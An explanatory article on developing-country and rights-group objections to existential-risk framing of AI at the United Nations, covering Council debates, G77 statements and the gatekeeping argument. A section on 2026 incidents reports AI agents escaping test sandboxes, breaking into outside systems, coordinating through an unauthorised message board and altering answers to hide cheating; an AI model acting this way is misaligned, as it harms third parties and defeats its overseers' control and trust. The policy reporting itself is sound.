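# Global South and civil-society objections to existential-risk framing at the United Nations

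## What is the existential-risk framing, and how did it reach the United Nations?

The existential-risk framing of artificial intelligence (AI) treats AI governance mainly as the task of preventing human extinction or the loss of human control over advanced systems. Scientists and company executives brought it to the United Nations (UN) from 2023 onward, and by September 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, was using its language. Many governments of developing countries object to it, as do digital-rights organisations and some scholars. Some reject the framing outright, while others grant that the danger may be real but ask the UN to deal first with other problems, such as surveillance, discrimination, or the shortage of computing power and skills in poorer countries.

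### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One example, which Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave the Security Council in July 2023, is that people might one day build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, without giving it any practical reason to protect them. The United Nations recorded his remarks in *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*.

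A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. An example is a terrorist group using an AI model to design a pathogen that kills a million people. The distinction between catastrophic and existential risk matters because a government can think extinction is far-fetched and still fear such an attack.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) might copy itself onto outside servers and keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. The term applies whether the result is an expensive clean-up, a limited disaster, or extinction.

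Present harms are damage that AI systems already do, such as unlawful surveillance, discriminatory decisions and exploited labour. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for theft after face-recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a security video. People who warn of larger dangers do not generally deny such harms. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is perhaps the most prominent of them at the UN. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), a submission to a United States advisory committee, he listed bias and discrimination among the "better researched and established" risks. He expected direct threats from misuse to follow within one to three years.

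Speakers at the UN do not keep to these definitions. Ecuador's delegate, speaking about autonomous weapons, told the Council in 2023 that the "robotization of conflict" was an existential challenge. When a minister calls something existential, it is often safest to read the word as "very grave" unless the rest of the speech shows otherwise.

### Who takes part, and what each body can do

In UN usage, the Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific as a political grouping. It has no official list of members, but the Group of 77 and China (G77) has a defined membership. Seventy-seven developing countries founded the G77 in 1964, and it now has more than 130 members. China negotiates alongside the group but does not consider itself a member. The members agree on a common position and one country presents it for all of them, which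 makes it influential in any forum where each state has one vote. Members can still take their own positions elsewhere, and several have done so on AI.

Civil society consists of organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions and charities. Those with UN accreditation may attend many meetings, circulate written statements and sometimes speak, but they cannot vote. Outsiders may speak in the Security Council only if invited under rule 39 of its rules of procedure. The UN Security Council's record of its *9821st meeting* (2024) shows that the president used this rule to invite Meta's chief AI scientist in December 2024.

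Five bodies or groups of bodies matter here, and their powers differ widely.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do about AI | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 member states, one vote each | Pass resolutions, create new bodies, open treaty negotiations | Bind states through a resolution on AI |
| Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent members with a veto | Impose obligations on all states when it finds a threat to peace | Act over the veto of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States |
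| Human rights bodies | The 47-state Human Rights Council, independent experts, treaty committees and the High Commissioner's office | Investigate, report, interpret treaties, criticise governments by name | Compel a state or a company to comply |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (Scientific Panel) | 40 experts serving in their own right | Assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and publish the evidence | Prescribe policy, inspect companies, study military AI |
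| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Global Dialogue) | All states, with companies, scientists and civil society taking part | Meet yearly to compare approaches and look for common ground | Make binding rules, take up military AI |

Only the Security Council could impose limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and it is badly placed to do so because the United States and China each hold a veto. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, told UN News (2026) that the frontier developers are basically concentrated in those two countries.

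World leaders promised the Panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the Assembly set them up the following August. Neither has any power of enforcement, so they can offer only evidence and a place to talk. That helps explain why so much of the argument at the UN is about framing. For most of the states involved, deciding what counts as the problem is nearly the only influence they have.

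### From one sentence to the Council chamber

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not specify a mechanism, probability or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It also gave sceptics little to examine beyond the signatories' standing. Within two weeks Guterres told reporters that the alarm was loudest among the technology's own developers, and that the world should take them seriously.

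The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI that July, under a British presidency. Guterres first described how fast AI was spreading and its promise for development, then turned to harms that were already visible. He cited the High Commissioner for Human Rights on bias, discrimination and authoritarian surveillance, then discussed cyberattacks, disinformation and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. He advised addressing existing challenges while building the capacity to respond to future ones, and welcomed proposals for a new UN entity to help govern AI.

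Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke next. According to the United Nations summary, he focused on AI systems' openness to misuse and their unpredictability, and asked governments to develop reliable ways of testing them. Zeng, the Chinese academic from Beijing, rather than Clark, brought the word "extinction" into the Council's formal debate on AI. Zeng considered the AI of 2023 to be information processing without understanding, but still thought that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, because nobody had found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weakness.

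Over the next year and a half, Council members also met informally on narrower matters, such as hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The United States chaired the second formal meeting, in December 2024, where Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an invited expert, disputed the framing. He told the Council there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk" and that they were not a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks.

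LeCun's claim was narrower than it sounds. In the same speech he said that AI would at some point surpass human intellectual abilities, probably within a decade or two, and that guardrails on its behaviour would keep superintelligent systems under human control. He was confident about the present because he believed AI still had no persistent memory and could not really reason or plan. That description no longer fit the agents of 2026. His prediction about guardrails is still disputed.

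The other expert, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, spoke mainly about concentration. She said that a few very large corporations and select nations controlled much of the innovation in AI, and she wanted public investment and a multilateral research institute in response. Guterres insisted that humans must keep control over decisions, above all those on the use of force.

By the Council's open debate on 24 September 2025, chaired by the South Korean president Lee Jae Myung, loss of control had become a main theme of the expert testimony. Bengio told the Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. He said scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people. He named three dangers: loss of human control;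 malicious use in bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation; and a disproportionate concentration of economic, political or military power. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued instead for smaller and cheaper systems, and pointed out that leading models work poorly in many languages other than English.

The American representative made the sharpest rejection of the framing that day, listing "so-called 'existential risks'" alongside social equity and climate among what he called ideological fixations that endanger progress. He also rejected any centralised international control of AI. Several African ministers complained instead about dependence and exclusion. Dislike of the extinction warning is therefore not particular to the Global South, and some of those who dislike it have almost nothing else in common.

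### The incidents of 2026

Up to this point the briefers had been describing something that might happen. Over the summer of 2026 they acquired cases.

In May, OpenAI agents took part in an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and reached a database of health statistics. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments that keep a test away from the real internet, during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's own forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to a Scientific Panel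 brief described in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). Anthropic disclosed four test incidents of its own, in which Claude models had reached live systems belonging to other organisations.

Much of this evidence comes from the companies that built the agents, but the victim of the July attack reconstructed it independently, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the June breach. The record is enough to establish that agents have acted outside their confinement and against their instructions. The incidents are direct evidence about control, but none came near a catastrophe, so any conclusion about extinction requires extrapolation.

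### September 2026

On 16 September, six days before world leaders gathered in New York, Guterres told reporters that the world faced three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports that he gave nearly half of his remarks to AI and said that voluntary pauses in development would fail if only a few countries observed them. He repeated the three threats to the leaders on 22 September, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). Inequality does not threaten extinction, so he was plainly not using the strict definition. But the list helped him by putting the warning favoured by AI scientists beside two that developing countries had pressed for decades.

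Between those two speeches, on 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. Pointing to systems that had got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation, the signatories made three requests:

- that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
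- that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- that UN member states explore an international institution able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses a threshold of capability.

The text refers to serious risks to safety and security and to keeping AI under human direction, but it never uses the words "extinction" or "existential". It also calls for oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries signed at the outset, including Kenya's William Ruto and South Africa's Cyril Ramaphosa, as did the president of the European Commission. No one signed for the United States or China, whose companies the proposal would mostly affect.

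Two days later the Security Council, under a French presidency, held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including possible loss of human control. France had to show that the subject belonged there, since the Council deals with international peace and security. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

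Bengio, by then co-chair of the Scientific Panel, called the dangers "real and imminent". He said that over the summer the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person had done them, and had changed their answers to hide their cheating. He criticised the companies whose chiefs were briefing the Council that day, saying they admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solution. Stanciuc reports that he acknowledged a common suspicion that such warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. His proposals included licensing for frontier AI, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting one.

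The three company heads took different positions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI, managed badly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). He warned that AI could be misused for biological weapons and that developers could lose control of it if its capabilities outgrew their ability to manage them. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the July attack, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and secure them. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents.

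Clément Delangue warned against fear even though his company, Hugging Face, was the one under attack. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports his view that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were a person should not drive decisions. He thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers might outmatch defenders and a few firms or states might hold capabilities that all others lacked. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and he favoured open-source tools to spread capability and control. Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools carried more restrictions.

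The United States had not softened its position much since 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Interest in AI extended well beyond the Council. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during that year's high-level week of the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The figure covers concerns of every kind, so it does not show how many of those leaders were concerned about extinction.

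Two months later the discussion moved to a developing country, when Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked member states to work out a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him describing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, reported support among participants for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Participants also wanted shared regional pools of processors, so that poorer countries would have at least a basic level of computing power of their own, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

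## What do developing-country governments object to?

Most developing-country governments at the UN ask for access to AI and a say in its rules, as did the participants in Bridgetown who wanted regional pools of processors. These governments usually don't mention extinction in their speeches. Nigeria and Argentina go further and refuse to start from risk at all. Pakistan takes the danger seriously but fears that a few countries and companies will use it to justify keeping the technology to themselves.

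*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from the high-level week of September 2026, quoting only a sentence or two from most leaders. These excerpts show what each leader chose to stress, but a leader who left out extinction may still think it possible.

### Nigeria and Argentina

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivered President Bola Tinubu's statement to the General Assembly on 24 September, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but pointed to its uses in health care, education, farming and government. He objected to basing policy on fear, without arguing that the warnings were false. In November 2023, Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic,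 harm" from the most capable models.

The main safety proposals before the UN, such as testing before release and licences for frontier AI, would mostly apply to American and Chinese developers, so it is unclear what Nigeria would give up. Nigeria could still lose indirectly if the rules made models more expensive, delayed their release abroad, or stopped companies from publishing powerful models that Nigerian firms can now adapt for free.

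Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected in principle to government control over AI innovation, which he said on 23 September meant "granting some people … the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies operating with AI agents. If limited liability means a cap on damages, anyone harmed by an AI agent, as Hugging Face was by OpenAI's agents, would bear more of the cost.

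Milei's position is closer to Washington's than to the G77's. President Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a republished Reuters report. The United Arab Emirates had raised a milder worry about regulation at the Security Council's first AI meeting in July 2023. It wanted guardrails but warned that too many rules could stifle innovation in emerging nations, according to the machine-generated summary in Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting*.

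### Access and a say in the rules

The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, put the more common view to the Council on 23 September 2026. She said developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or simply receive standards they had little part in writing. On the same day, the country's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund for capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, institutions and infrastructure they lack.

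Suminwa also brought up cobalt, which Congo mines more of than any other country. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, likewise cited Africa's critical minerals in claiming a stake in the rules, and he wanted more of the processing done on the continent. This is partly bargaining, since the AI industry needs their countries' metals and they expect more in return than the chance to buy finished products.

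The other requests differ more than their similar wording suggests. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, so that today's digital divide would not become an AI divide (the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and the ability to shape and govern AI). India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. India can realistically train large models, so it mostly needs other countries not to obstruct it, whereas Bangladesh needs their help.

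Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who chaired the Assembly's debate, reduced the subject to questions about who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for the harm. None of these questions is about how likely a catastrophe is, though someone who thinks one very likely could still raise them all.

Barbados and South Africa show that a government's failure to mention existential risk is weak evidence of what it believes. Jahangir and Hendrix quote Mia Mottley telling the Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Two months later she hosted the Bridgetown summit on AI safety. Lamola called for an African role three days after his president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. These governments object to being left out of the decisions, but they can still believe the risk is real.

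### The G77 statement of July 2026

Uruguay's delegation delivered the most considered joint position for the Group of 77 and China (2026) at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July. The Group first praised the new UN bodies and noted that the Scientific Panel's first report had confirmed what developing countries had long said about concentration. It then stated its premise that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue".

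The reasoning behind the premise is practical. AI could improve schools, clinics, farms and public administration, but the Group does not expect this to happen automatically. It depends on whether poorer countries have the infrastructure, money and technology, and also the "policy space", meaning the freedom to choose their own policies. The Group added that the next divide would be less about access to AI than about the capacity to develop it, govern it and adapt it to local conditions. It then made four requests:

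1. Make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, reaching universities, research centres and regulators as well as training courses, and accompanied by technology transfer.
2. Put into practice the Secretary-General's options for voluntary financing, so that countries can pay for all this.
3. Use the yearly Dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical help as well as to exchange views.
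4. Have the Panel, the Dialogue and the UN agencies work together, so that evidence informs decisions and decisions lead to practical support.

None of the four would restrict any AI system or any developer.

The Group addressed safety in three sentences near the end of its statement, after a passage on national sovereignty. It recognised the importance of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It called transparency, accountability, human oversight, safeguards against bias and respect for international law essential, but did not include human rights in that list. It then said these principles must come with concrete support so that all countries can implement them.

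The Group's statement never mentioned extinction or catastrophe, and its closest reference to loss of control was "human oversight". It used the word "risks" only once, as a verb, where the Group worried that AI "risks reinforcing existing inequalities". The Group proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships, a standard the Dialogue could fully meet without making any model safer.

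Still, this is an order of priorities, not a denial. A text that so many governments must accept tends to keep only what none of them opposes. Uruguay also spoke more than two months before Australia disclosed the breach of its health database.

There is a serious argument for the condition attached to the safety passage. A ministry cannot apply a testing standard if nobody there can test a model. If that is right, some of the capacity-building the Group wants is safety work, although the Group presented it as development.

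### The road to July, and the South Centre

The Group of 77 and China spoke several times while the co-chairs prepared the Dialogue. On 13 January 2026 it asked for financing, capacity-building, technology transfer and a process led by governments. The only danger it named was a wider gap between countries.

On 8 April the Group of 77 and China responded to the co-chairs' proposed themes, which covered AI's effects on society, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. The Group supported the themes overall and then listed what it found missing:

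- a clearer link to the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set themselves for 2030;
- financing, including a proposed Global Fund on AI;
- the energy and water that data centres use, and the mining of minerals for AI, often in the Global South;
- effects on jobs;
- the accountability of technology companies;
- "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council.

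The bloc did not ask the co-chairs to drop the safety theme or give it less time, which is perhaps the best evidence that it wants to add to the agenda rather than remove catastrophic risk from it. It also asked for travel support for delegates and no overlapping sessions, because many of its members send small delegations that cannot attend two sessions at once and must be present to have a say in the rules.

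The Group of 77 and China made the sharpest statement on 8 May. It said that a small number of countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", controlled AI's data, infrastructure and computing power. It raised algorithmic bias and the misuse of AI for surveillance and manipulation, and feared that systems trained on a few languages would erode the others. It also said: "Voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks." The Group was discussing bias, opacity and surveillance, so this was not a call to license frontier AI, although Yoshua Bengio might have used the same words. Still, a government that accepts the statement will find it harder to defend voluntary promises on loss of control. Nobody speaking for the Group took up loss of control that day because the session dealt only with AI's social effects and the AI divide.

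By July, the references to surveillance, sanctions and the North were gone. The Group gave no reason, but it may have wanted a text that potential donors could welcome.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries based in Geneva, told the July meeting in almost the same words that AI was a development issue first. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) sets out seven priorities:

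- treating a country's training data as a sovereign resource, so that the country controls how others mine it and shares in the gains;
- financing for infrastructure, including the Global Fund;
- partnerships for capacity-building, among them partnerships between developing countries;
- mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology;
- open-source AI, which countries can adapt to local languages without tying themselves to one supplier;
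- national regulations that work together without being identical;
- a real part for developing countries in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks.

The last of these is more specific than anything on safety in the G77's July statement. The South Centre also wants developing countries to have institutions able to test, evaluate and verify AI systems, so it is asking for a role in safety work.

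Its support for open-source AI is harder to reconcile with some safety proposals. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall them. This permanence is valuable to a university in Dhaka, but it worries people who expect a future model to help someone make bioweapons.

### What governments said before 2026

Governments were making these requests before the incidents of 2026, and several date from when the Council first took up AI. At the July 2023 meeting, Gabon and Mozambique said that countries had unequal means to develop AI and that this could deepen existing inequalities. In December 2024, Mozambique asked for technology transfer and for legally binding standards on AI in armed conflict.

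Ecuador's foreign minister, Gabriela Sommerfeld, told the same meeting that uncontrolled development could "concentrate power in a troubling manner". She supported international rules, possibly including a regulatory body for the physical products that make up AI. But according to the UN Security Council's record, she added that the new legal regime "must not serve to entrench a divided world order".

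African leaders used stronger language in the UN Security Council's open debate of September 2025. The main source for the debate is an automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", meaning that outsiders too often control technology and data taken from the communities most affected, leaving them dependent. Analysts at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also credit the phrase to Guyana, but it is not in the transcript of Guyana's speech. Mohamud wanted the Council to do more about AI risk, with Africans taking part. His priorities included global standards for responsible use and close monitoring of emerging AI threats, including autonomous weapons and disinformation.

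Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that the Global Dialogue would fail unless it dealt with sovereignty, security and development. On development, he said that internet coverage in Africa stood at 38 per cent, against more than 68 per cent worldwide. He added that the continent had 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations on information technology.

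Attaf said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones. The remark is mainly about who gets experimented on, though it is sometimes cited as a general complaint about AI. He also wanted only humans to decide on lethal force, and he wanted new weapons kept away from armed groups.

Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Musa Kabba, said the topic was "quite visceral" for Africans because advances in shipping had carried them into slavery and gunpowder had killed them in large numbers. He wanted a global framework to limit the consequences of "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". His examples are a reason to expect that people without a powerful technology will suffer from it first, including when it works exactly as its owners intend, but they are not evidence about whether advanced AI will escape human control.

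Other governments in the debate wanted firmer regulation. Panama's foreign minister said that private AI development could not keep escaping public scrutiny, called the lack of regulation a systemic risk and asked for independent audits. In *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, India's representative, Sibi George (2025), recalled his prime minister's call for standards that would address risks, build trust and spread the benefits.

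### New Delhi, February 2026

The clearest sign of changed priorities came from outside the UN. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first of the large AI summits to be held in the Global South. The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit.

By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration. One of its seven themes is "secure and trusted AI". The others are wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, science, social empowerment, human capital, and resilient and efficient systems. Frontier AI companies made two commitments in New Delhi, neither of which concerns dangerous capabilities. They committed to improve understanding of how people use AI and to strengthen the testing of models across languages and cultures.

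*Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, argues that New Delhi put at the centre many developing countries' priorities that earlier events had marginalised. The South Centre published the brief but does not adopt its views as its own. The trend began before India's event, since France had already called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Signatures on the declaration are a weak measure of commitment, because even Narayanan and Danish call its language aspirational.

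Guterres asked for a Global Fund for AI of 3 billion US dollars to give every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. The brief says that building a data centre in the Asia-Pacific region costs 5 to 6 million dollars per megawatt at the lower end, and cites an estimate that building in Africa costs 10 to 20 per cent more than the global average. At the Asia-Pacific price, the whole fund would pay for 500 to 600 megawatts of buildings, with nothing left for processors. OpenAI and its partners planned 1.2 gigawatts for a single site in Abilene, Texas. The fund could therefore give poorer countries the minimum Guterres intends, but it would not bring them close to the frontier.

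Narayanan and Danish also object to the Dialogue's venues. The first session was in Geneva, and the second will be in New York in May 2027. Travel and visa difficulties can keep delegates from poor countries from attending in either city, so Narayanan and Danish want the third session to be held in a developing country.

### The gatekeeping argument

Gatekeeping means using safety rules to keep control of a technology in a few countries or companies. The charge became pressing in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

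Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, answered them in the Security Council on 23 September. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) gives the fullest account. Dar's first priority was human judgement and control at every stage of AI's design and use, including the ability to limit how fast its capabilities grow. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports that he agreed competition was driving a race nobody could win safely. He then set a condition: "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

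Dar stated the argument briefly. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. To slow frontier AI, someone has to decide where the frontier lies, who may cross it and when.
2. At present the leading companies and their governments have most of the knowledge needed to decide.
3. They also gain from staying ahead, so they may choose limits that bind their followers more tightly than themselves.
4. The leaders keep the capabilities they already have, while latecomers meet licences, closed models or bans on buying chips. Existing divides grow, and a safety agenda turns into what Dar called technological exclusion.
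5. If control of AI fails anyway, every country suffers, including those that had no part in the decision.

Dar concluded that the decisions cannot rest with "a handful of companies or capitals" and belong in UN forums open to all states. This argument works only if the danger is real.

Pakistan had made parts of the case in 2025, when its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or of "technological monopoly", as reported in Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. It remained concerned about safety after the talk of pacing had died down. In November 2026 it urged the Council to adopt guardrails against an AI arms race and to keep nuclear decisions strictly under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race*.

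Pakistan's suspicion comes partly from experience with older technologies. In its *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, Pakistan's mission to the UN in Geneva supported a joint statement, delivered by China, on the right of all states to peaceful uses of science and technology. That phrase reflects a familiar grievance about nuclear trade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five states as nuclear powers and promised the others help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions for nuclear sales. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty. It has not made one for Pakistan, which had not joined either.

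The G77's complaints are about sanctions and export controls. In its May statement, the Group of 77 and China asked states to examine carefully any measures that "restrict technology flows", because they could widen the AI divide. In January 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that let 18 allies and partners buy advanced AI chips almost freely and capped sales to most other countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria. It announced that May that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The US government's main worry was that chips would reach China, and it did not need to invoke extinction risk to justify the caps. Similar restrictions could therefore continue even if the UN stopped discussing existential risk.

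In 2023 Guterres named the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model for an AI body. The agency inspects nuclear sites and helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. A similar AI agency could offer developing countries access to AI in return for inspection, which is close to the G77's demand that safety principles come with concrete support.

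Pakistan's own position contains two tensions. In a written submission on military AI, Pakistan warned that the technology's spread could start new arms races and that armed groups might acquire it. In the same submission, it called AI general-purpose and its peaceful uses integral to development. Both points are reasonable, but a model that can help a hospital plan treatment may also help a militia plan an attack, so limiting the second use can easily limit the first. Dar also asked states to avoid fragmented governance and work through the UN, and he did not want to leave a few capitals in charge. He then praised the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Pakistan is joining as a founding member, though it is an initiative of Beijing, one of those capitals.

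The argument's weakest step is the one from slowing down to exclusion. A slowdown that binds only the leading developers would narrow the gap, since everyone else could keep going. Amodei's proposal, as far as it went, was for a slowdown of this kind. But such a slowdown probably would not last, as Guterres had warned of voluntary pauses. As followers caught up, the leaders would either resume the race or demand that the followers slow down too. A slowdown that works will therefore eventually bind countries outside the present frontier. Those countries are unlikely to accept limits they had no part in writing, so supporters of pacing have a practical reason, apart from fairness, to include them early.

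## Why do rights organisations object, and which harms do they say are neglected?

Several rights organisations have attacked the existential-risk framing by name. They say it draws attention away from people whom AI systems are harming now, and some add that governments could use it to excuse those harms. These organisations focus on the AI that police forces, welfare offices and employers already use, whereas most G77 governments want more AI than they have. The UN's High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, worries about the same present harms, but in September 2026 he said that he also took the extinction warning seriously.

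### The explicit objections

AlgorithmWatch's *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) is among the clearest objections to the framing that anyone has sent to the UN itself. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, wrote it in reply to the interim report of an advisory body on AI that Guterres had appointed in 2023. It faulted the report's "existential threat" rhetoric, which it traced to longtermism (the view that protecting the very long-term future is a leading moral priority) and, in passing, to money from technology firms and investors. It called this rhetoric dangerous for two reasons:

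- it distracts from real, existing problems;
- from a longtermist perspective, someone could justify present harms for the sake of a greater good in the future.

AlgorithmWatch gave no evidence for the factual claim about distraction, known as the distraction hypothesis. The claim about justifying harm is a moral worry about adding up lives. Suppose the future could hold a trillion people. A policy that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives on average, and anyone who simply adds up lives might accept a good deal of surveillance today for the sake of such a policy. Human rights law instead forbids some acts, such as torture, whatever the benefit, and allows governments to limit certain other rights only by law and only as far as necessary.

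AlgorithmWatch concluded that longtermism is "diametrically opposed" to a human rights perspective. That may be true of the crude version above, but people can fear an AI catastrophe without being longtermists. Human rights law also covers future dangers. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats. If an AI disaster is reasonably foreseeable, governments have to guard against it for human rights reasons, so the question is whether the evidence shows that it is.

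AlgorithmWatch wanted work on "yet unknowable harms" to wait until governments had dealt with existing ones. It quoted Türk's advice to begin with the harms that people experience "and will likely experience", but recommended a narrower focus on those that exist today. It acknowledged that the interim report was not all about doom, and welcomed its passages on biometric surveillance and on risks that come more from people than from AI.

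The organisation was just as suspicious of optimistic forecasts. It wrote that the report's section on opportunities "reeks of techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can fix problems with political causes. It argued that poverty and hunger come largely from causes such as colonial exploitation, unequal power and war. This argument is awkward for the G77, which wants AI chiefly for development.

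The complaint about distraction is older than the UN's advisory body and was already prominent in the campaign around the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Damini Satija of Amnesty International said the summit must not "be led by speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. Her examples came from Europe, where British officials had unfairly singled out disabled people for benefit fraud investigations and the Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory system to look for child benefit fraud.

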